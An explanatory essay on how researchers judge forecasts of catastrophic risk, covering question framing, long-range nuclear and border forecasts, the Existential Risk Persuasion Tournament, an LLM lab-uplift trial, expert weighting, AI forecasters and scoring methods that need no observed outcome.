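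The form of the question can matter even more. Alongside the tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment with members of the public. The 912 college graduates it surveyed gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked respondents from the same sample to give their estimates in the form "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The earlier medians were 750,000 times higher for extinction and 600,000 times higher for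 extinction caused by AI.

At least one set of answers must be badly wrong, but we have no outcome to check them against. A government should make preventing extinction one of its first concerns if the chance is 5%. But if the chance is 1 in 15 million, a citizen is 50 times more likely to die from lightning than to see humanity end by 2100.

The follow-up changed two things at once, the form of the answer and the examples. Some readers thought the form mattered most, because people who see a percentage scale tend to choose a number between 1 and 99. Others suspected the examples had pulled the answers down. One reader suggested giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group odds with only everyday examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. That would separate the two explanations.

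It is also unclear how far the result applies to the people whose forecasts governments might use. In the tournament itself, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, thought that the form of the question probably affected these groups less. Most of the experts had already formed views on the subject, and superforecasters are more used to probabilities than the public.

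That seems plausible, but a critic pointed out that a smaller effect could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, both groups would still be much less affected than the public. Asking experts and superforecasters both versions of the question would settle the matter. The employee mentioned a project already under way on forecasting low probabilities, and the institute listed better ways of eliciting them among its next steps.

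### Borders and bombs over 25 years

Nearly all the IARPA questions resolved within about a year, while forecasts of catastrophe often cover decades. One of the few long-run records comes from questions the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997, the last of which became fully resolvable in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

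In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. He left out countries like Iceland, whose nuclear future was too easy to predict. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible changes to national borders, through secession, force or negotiation. The 13 forecasters in 1988 included four specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 34 in 1997 included 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. The others were well-educated generalists.

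The table shows the results for the 25-year forecasts.

| | Nuclear status: specialists | Nuclear status: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast where a change happened | 72% | 52% | 37% | 41% |
| Average forecast where none happened | 9% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Brier score from always giving the base rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

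Everyone beat the base rate, even though Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from later outcomes, which no forecaster could have known. Specialists did clearly better than generalists on nuclear weapons but no better on borders, possibly because the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes.

The results don't support a simple rule that people overestimate rare events. Averaged over the three periods, the nuclear forecasts were about two percentage points too high and the border forecasts about two points too low. The largest gap was for nuclear weapons over 25 years, where the forecasts averaged six points above the true frequency of 12%.

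Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists exaggerated the risk of countries acquiring nuclear weapons less than generalists did. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring them, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study, since their careers benefit when others take those dangers seriously.

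Perfect recalibration would have improved the generalists' average Brier score on the nuclear questions only from 0.057 to 0.054, still much worse than the specialists' 0.034. The generalists did worse because they knew less about which countries were likely to build a bomb.

The evidence is limited, despite the many forecasts, because only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan's tests followed India's, so these events were not all independent. Tetlock and colleagues compared the groups on 126 combinations of country, year and period, but every case of a country going nuclear came from the same three countries. As a check, they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired a bomb, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired one as well,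 the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

The study also provides little evidence about how well people judge probabilities below 10%. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, and a forecaster who put the chance at 4% gave the same answer as one who put it at 0.01%. Tetlock and colleagues now recommend asking whether an event will ever happen and, if so, by what dates it will be 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened. Forecasters could then express a small risk over a short period without choosing from a list of round numbers.

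Many forecasters also had trouble extending their estimates to longer periods. A constant risk of 10% every five years adds up to 41% over 25 years. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk figure. A risk can fall over time, but people who stay too close to their first estimate will understate the long-run danger even if that estimate is right.

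### A nuclear attack that didn't happen

In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of specialists on the spread of nuclear weapons. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 20%. No attack occurred, but that is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high, since it implied an 80% chance of no attack.

The specialists may have overestimated the risk, but the decade without an attack is very weak evidence that they did. Suppose a rival had put the chance of an attack at 2%, against the specialists' 20%, and an observer began with even odds between the two forecasts. The quiet decade multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.80, to about 1.2 to 1 in the rival's favour, so the observer's confidence in the specialists' figure falls from 50% to 45%. A single attack would have moved the odds to 10 to 1 in the specialists' favour.

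After one decade without an attack, even a rival who had called an attack impossible would have been favored over the specialists by only 1.25 to 1. At that rate, it would take 14 such decades in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1. Surveying more specialists would not have sped this up, because they would all have been forecasting the same decade, but asking the same specialists about other dangers could have. If they had given a 20% chance to each of 12 unrelated disasters and none had happened, their forecasts would have looked doubtful, because there would be only a 7% chance of seeing no disasters if the forecasts were right.

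In 1997 Tetlock had asked his forecasters a similar question, about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. The generalists' average forecast was 13% for the next ten years and 18% for the next 25. The proliferation specialists gave 5% and 11%. By 2022 no such attack had happened, and the generalists' average Brier penalty on the 25-year question was 0.07, against 0.02 for the specialists. These penalties make the difference in skill look larger than the evidence supports. If we treat the two averages as rival forecasts, 25 years without an attack shift the odds towards the specialists' forecast by a factor of only 1.09.

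Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists would then have had the worse Brier penalty, 0.85 against 0.73, and the worse logarithmic penalty, 3.21 against 2.63. This was inevitable because they had given war the lower probability. Tetlock and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score for such questions.

The specialists and generalists also gave average forecasts of 29% and 30% for the next 50 years, and 40% and 42% for the next 100 years. These averages are so close that, even if the specialists earned their better scores, those scores are of little help in choosing which long-run estimate to use.

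## Does short-run accuracy show whose catastrophe estimates to trust?

Groups that disagree about the risk of a catastrophe usually have forecasting records on other questions. An observer could score both groups on questions that resolve within a few years, then give more weight to the more accurate group's forecasts for 2100. Anyone who quotes superforecasters on human extinction relies on some version of this reasoning, because researchers selected them for their accuracy on short-run questions.

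Using short-run accuracy to decide whose catastrophe estimates to trust assumes that skill carries over from one kind of question to the other. It might, since people who start from base rates and avoid claiming certainty should do better on most questions, including distant ones. But most things change little in a year or two, so a good short-run record may partly reflect a habit of expecting little to change. That habit could also lead a forecaster to underestimate the probability of a catastrophe.

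Suppose an observer can't choose between Alice's and Bob's long-run forecasts, and Alice then clearly beats Bob on short-run questions. If short-run winners turn out to be the better long-run forecasters 70% of the time, the observer should be 70% confident that Alice is the better long-run forecaster. If they do so only 50% of the time, the observer has learned nothing from Alice's win, and more short-run questions wouldn't help. Estimating this percentage would require many pairs of forecasters whose long-run questions have also resolved, and for catastrophes there are hardly any. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues describe existential risk as a field with "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

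### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to look for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked on 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100. (Some of the institute's posts, including *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swap the two group sizes.) The experts, 32 of whom specialized in AI, weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

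The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they could read another team's arguments and revise their forecasts. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The figures for AI catastrophe come from You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference page. They are less certain than the others because the page's 3.9% figure for AI extinction doesn't match the 3% reported elsewhere.

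| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | about 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. Karger and colleagues think the groups' failure to converge would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. Participants have also offered a simpler explanation, that they were tired by the time the two groups began to talk to each other.

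Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This makes it hard to settle the dispute with early results, because if two people agree about 2025 and disagree only about 2100, nothing that happens in 2025 can be evidence for one view over the other.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The resolved questions covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarises the results.

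Both groups underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than most participants had expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The experts had given these outcomes probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, and the superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. In July 2025, AI systems also performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts' average probability for the four outcomes was 24.6%, and the superforecasters' was 9.7%.

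These results favour the experts, but how strongly depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If we assume they were, and treat each group's figure as a single forecast, multiplying the four likelihood ratios moves the odds towards the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models were improving. If we count them as one surprise, the factor is closer to 3.

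The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI.

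Over all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. If skill on short-run questions carries over to forecasting catastrophes, these results are a reason to discount the public's estimates of extinction risk, but they don't help anyone choose between the experts and the superforecasters.

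Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

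This is a problem for the argument from track records. If the best short-run record always deserved the most trust, we would have to trust an algorithm that predicts no change over most of the participants, and that algorithm would put the chance of human extinction at zero. We don't trust that estimate because we know the algorithm did well for a reason unrelated to extinction. Some of the human forecasters' success may have the same explanation.

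Even the experts' better record on AI progress bears on only part of the question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI capable of threatening humanity will exist by 2100, and a 0.76% chance that it will cause extinction if it exists. Multiplying these gives 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate. If rapid progress convinced her that such AI was certain to arrive by 2100, her forecast would double to 0.76%, still about a quarter of the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement would be about what such systems would do and whether people could control them, and benchmark scores are weak evidence on both points.

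### A correlation of about zero

The institute also divided individual participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

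Accuracy and beliefs about risk could still be related. Even if all 169 participants had answered every question, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.15. Luck widens this range because a score on 38 questions is an imperfect measure of skill, especially when several questions depend on the same trend. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear in the data as about 0.15.

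Another reason for caution would remain even with more data. Skill on short-run questions could carry over perfectly to catastrophes without short-run accuracy correlating with catastrophe estimates. If the true chance of extinction were 2%, accurate forecasters might give estimates close to it, while inaccurate ones gave estimates scattered widely on both sides. The two groups could then have the same median, so accuracy would not predict whether someone's estimate was high or low. It would predict only how far the estimate was from the true chance, and nobody can measure that distance.

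More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. A yes would multiply the odds in favour of the experts by 9, while a no would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters by only 1.09. The 2030 results should also show whether the forecasters who were accurate over three years are accurate over eight.

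### Predicting a laboratory trial

A short-run question may be more informative if it concerns a step towards the catastrophe. One fear about AI is that chatbots will help untrained people make a dangerous virus. In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested part of this in a randomised trial (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

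They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted laboratory tasks without human guidance. The main test was whether they completed three tasks that represent the core steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

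In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures before the results were out. The table gives their median forecasts. The last column divides the second figure by the first to show how much each group expected AI to help.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
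|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates and the virologists were furthest away, although they knew the most about laboratory work. The order is reversed for the ratio between those rates, because the virologists overestimated the novices so much in both conditions that their forecasts left less room for AI to help. A government deciding whether to restrict these systems needs to know how much difference they make, so the superforecasters' record isn't obviously better. The groups were also small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

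The trial refutes some of these forecasts much more clearly than others. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. But the trial doesn't rule out the forecast that AI would a little more than double the success rate, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success with AI would have made the two rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

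Other results suggest that AI helped a little. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. Growing cells succeeded for 69% of those with AI and 55% of those without. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

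Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial gave a median of 0.18%, and their forecasts varied nearly as much. So someone's accuracy on the trial was a poor guide to their outbreak forecast.

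Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change could be reasonable, even after such a large surprise. A forecaster who thought that a third of the risk came from novices with AI would lower her forecast only to 0.2%, even if she saw proof that AI was useless to them. The other two-thirds might come from skilled scientists or laboratory accidents, which the trial didn't examine.

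The trial also left out much of what a novice would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants practised separate tasks without joining them into one project. The models were from 2025, while the outbreak question was about 2028. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Forecasters did think the proxy mattered. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If only 5% of novices with AI succeeded, the median outbreak forecast was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, against 5% without AI, it was 0.7%, and if 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. A tenfold rise in the success rate raised the forecast a little more than fourfold.

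No trial of this kind can show whether these adjustments are the right size, because any estimate of how novices' success affects the risk of outbreaks is itself a forecast about an event that almost never happens. An observer relying on outbreaks alone would need about 16,000 independent years to reach odds of 20 to 1 on whether 0.2% or 0.3% was right. The forecasts were closer together in the second survey, but by then the participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, and people can converge on a wrong number.

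### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and scientists have a more formal way of using test questions, called the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Experts estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure, along with others from the same field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst uses each expert's performance on the second set to decide how much weight to give that expert.

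For each quantity, an expert typically gives three figures: one she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. If her probabilities are accurate, about 5% of the true values will fall below her lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest. The model's score for statistical accuracy is roughly the chance that an expert with accurate probabilities would have results at least as far from these percentages as hers.

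With ten test questions, an expert who has one true value below her range, one above it and four in each of the two middle ranges scores about 0.83 for accuracy. An overconfident expert with four values below, four above and one in each middle range scores about 0.000005. The analyst multiplies this accuracy score by an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a threshold get no weight.

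Many experts do badly on such tests. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. It would therefore be useful if the weights could pick out the accurate experts. But the quantities of interest are rarely observed, so analysts can seldom check the weighted forecasts directly.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the experts' weights with some of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that many wins would be about 0.1%.

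However, the gain came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the simple average but scored only about three-quarters as high on statistical accuracy. That trade-off may be worthwhile for many engineering problems, but the simple average could be safer if the aim is to avoid being surprised by an extreme outcome.

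Earlier checks had mixed results. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng used the same method and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

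Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weighting. Their example has one expert who says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another who says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. A missing head would also get only 32%, so the weighted forecast looks worse than it is whichever toss is removed. The bias is real, but Cooke was defending his own method, and equal weights did better in some studies even in his test. In one study, they did better however many questions he and Colson used to set the performance weights.

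The evidence that skill carries over is better for the model than for the tournament, because the test questions come from the experts' own field and many studies have found similar results. But cross-validation shows only that skill carries over from one test question to another, not to the quantity of interest. The test questions are much further from that quantity for an AI catastrophe than for the spread of a fish species. Each of the 33 panels also answered only 7 to 17 test questions. That is enough to expose an expert whose 90% ranges are far too narrow, but not to distinguish experts who are good at judging risks of 0.1% from those who aren't.

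### AI systems as forecasters

The same argument now applies to AI systems. If one forecasts as well as superforecasters on questions that resolve, a government might ask it for the probability of a catastrophe. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead by a modest margin on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quoted top human forecasters who were no longer confident of beating AI systems.

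That month the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data were compatible with equal skill or with a moderate advantage for either side. The institute said the results fitted parity better than a win for AI, and noted that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

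Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to comparing constantly improving systems with people who had forecast once, two years earlier. It also pointed out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had received with the questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recounts this reply and examines how much forecasters add to those prices.

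ForecastBench scores can be put on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. On the market questions, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. If tested alone, the superforecasters and Cassi's system would each have done significantly better than the price. Others had singled them out beforehand, so there is some evidence that both added information beyond the price.

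The superforecasters and AI systems had also answered different questions. The superforecasters' score rests on 57 resolved market questions from July 2024, while AI systems had answered up to 3,076 others. The institute adjusts for difficulty, so the comparison depends on that adjustment. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual bots on a separate leaderboard run by Metaculus. It also argues against trusting claims of parity from papers that test models on already resolved questions, because information about the answers can leak into the test.

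The institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which should make the comparison fairer. But even if an AI system clearly matched the superforecasters, that would give us no more reason to trust it on catastrophes than to trust them, and the tournament found no sign that their short-run accuracy extends to catastrophes. Also, about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd is nearly certain of the outcome before any model answers. A system that does well by starting from a good price may do much worse on a question that has no reliable price.

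AI systems do have one advantage as research subjects, which is that they can answer thousands of questions. Researchers could therefore measure quite precisely whether the systems that forecast best over three months also forecast best over five years, though they would still have to wait five years for the results. Asking about past decades would avoid the wait, but the systems' training data already include what happened.

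## Can forecasts be scored without an outcome?

It takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, a Telling the Future newsletter post by a participant in the project that identified the first superforecasters. That project needed nine months to collect enough outcomes. For catastrophes the wait could last centuries, so researchers have looked for scores they can calculate as soon as the forecasts are in. Some compare a person's forecasts with other people's, and others check whether the person's own forecasts contradict each other.

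### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate. The organisers pay each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. They can pay her the same day, even if the question is about 2100.

Their example has three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If all three say zero, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, so agreeing on zero is stable. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes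 the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

This works less well when forecasters have private information. Suppose everyone starts with a 10% estimate for some disaster, and each person then sees one piece of evidence. The evidence has an 80% chance of being alarming if the disaster is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Alarming evidence should raise a forecaster's estimate to 31%, and reassuring evidence should lower it to 2.7%. If Alice sees alarming evidence, she thinks there is only a 38% chance that another forecaster saw the same, so she expects his forecast to average 13.5%. If the organisers pay her by the squared distance from his forecast, she should report 13.5%, although she believes 31%. He will reason the same way, which pulls both reports closer to the original 10%.

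Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Alice can then use the article in her forecast and expect the other team to have used it too.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. For each quantity, participants gave a central estimate and four other figures marking out a range. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups with different ways to win a $100 prize, and recruited 17 superforecasters as well. The table gives each group's median error (lower is better),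 in standard deviations from the control group's average.

| Group and basis for prizes | People | Central estimates | All five figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery (control group) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters, closeness to the outcome | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central estimates, people who tried to match the superforecasters (the reciprocal group) did as well as people who tried to match the outcome, and both groups beat the control group. When all five figures in each forecast were scored together, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome group, a statistically significant difference. But that measure isn't a proper score. It adds up the squared distance between each figure and the outcome, so a forecaster does best by giving the same number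 five times, with no range. The outcome group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and wider on none, which may explain its advantage.

The experiment was easier than forecasting questions that can't be scored against an outcome, because the superforecasters had prizes for predicting the real outcomes. Participants in the reciprocal group were predicting the forecasts of people who were trying to be accurate, which gave them a reason to be accurate too. Two teams forecasting extinction by 2100 would be scored only against each other's forecasts.

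Karger and colleagues came closer to that situation in August 2020, when they asked two teams of about a dozen successful forecasters to predict US Covid deaths with and without each of 13 policies. The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies by predicted lives saved were similar, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, typically by about 15%.

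### Answers that are more common than people expect

In Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in *Science* in 2004, each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, so the method does not reward people for agreeing with the majority.

Let x_j be the share of people who choose answer j, and let y_j be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. If a respondent chooses answer k and predicts shares p_j, her score is

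log(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j log(p_j / x_j).

The first term rewards an answer that is surprisingly common. The sum reaches its maximum of zero when her predicted shares are exactly right. Prelec allows any positive weight on the sum. With the weight of one used here, the respondents' scores add up to zero.

Suppose a survey asks experts whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 1%. Every expert predicts that 20% will say yes, and 30% do. Those who say yes get log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, for their answer. Those who say no get log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. All of them lose 0.03 for their inaccurate predictions, so the minority who said yes score 0.38 in total and the majority who said no score −0.16.

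People have a reason to answer honestly because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. In the example, someone who saw the alarming evidence expects 38% of the others to have seen it too, while someone who saw reassuring evidence expects only 22% of the others to have seen the alarming evidence. Each therefore expects the group as a whole to underestimate how common her own opinion is, and so expects to score best by stating it.

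Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium under certain conditions. There must be enough respondents that no single answer affects the share of people giving each answer. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and each must update those beliefs only on her own opinion. Two respondents must draw the same inference about the others if and only if they hold the same opinion. Given the true distribution, knowing one person's opinion must not help predict another's. Experts on AI risk from rival schools of thought probably don't start with the same beliefs.

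The theorem is about honesty, and an honest opinion can be false. But Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to try to identify correct answers. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most people to get it wrong, so the correct answer turns out to be more popular than predicted. The method can therefore find the correct answer even when only a minority gives it, provided that the minority understands the majority's mistake. Karger and colleagues cite an online study in which the serum made survey answers more honest. However, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe the results for methods of this kind as limited and mixed.

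### Letting a late forecaster settle the market

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market in which the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and replace the current one with their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The organisers then pay earlier forecasters according to how much each moved the market towards the final forecast.

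If the market stood at m, a forecaster moved it to q, and the final forecast is r, she receives

r log(q/m) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − m)).

Suppose the market forecast is 10% when Alice arrives with her alarming evidence, and she moves it to 31%. She earns 0.57 if the final forecast is 60% and loses 0.20 if it is 5%.

Alice no longer has a reason to hedge towards 10%, because the final forecaster will have seen her report and will know everything she knows and more. She can't predict whether his extra evidence will raise or lower his forecast, so she expects his forecast to average 31%, which is her own belief.

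Alice has a reason to exaggerate. A false report misleads later forecasters, and two confident forecasts that roughly agree score higher than two uncertain ones that agree exactly. Srinivasan and colleagues show that enough later evidence makes the effect of a lie negligible. By their formula, if at least 20 later forecasters have evidence as good as Alice's, a false report can shift the final forecast she expects by at most about one percentage point. But if the evidence is only 55% likely to be alarming before a disaster and 45% likely otherwise, the same limit requires about 460 later forecasters. Evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe may be at least that weak.

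The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too little evidence comes after them to score their forecasts. For example, if the market has a 1% chance of closing after each report and the last 20 forecasters get the fee, it will have 100 forecasters on average. Each forecaster has an 82% chance of being paid based on the final forecast. If everyone repeats the current forecast, nobody improves on it, so the scoring formula pays them all zero.

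Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs, and each have evidence that is independent of the others' evidence, given the outcome. They call for experiments to test whether the method works with real people.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate. Researchers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long, and the market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. This accidental test is weak evidence that forecasts can be scored without outcomes, because the traders had thought that real outcomes would decide their payments. The survey argues that if everyone knew an ordinary market would settle at its own final price, it would be a bubble, since its contracts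 would have no value beyond what other traders would pay.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

None of these scores falls when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose both teams in a reciprocal tournament rely on a faulty study that estimates the risk of a catastrophe at twice its true level. Both teams' median forecasts will be too high, and everyone who trusted the study will score well. A forecaster who found the fault would expect to score worse if she corrected her forecast, unless she thought the other team would find it too.

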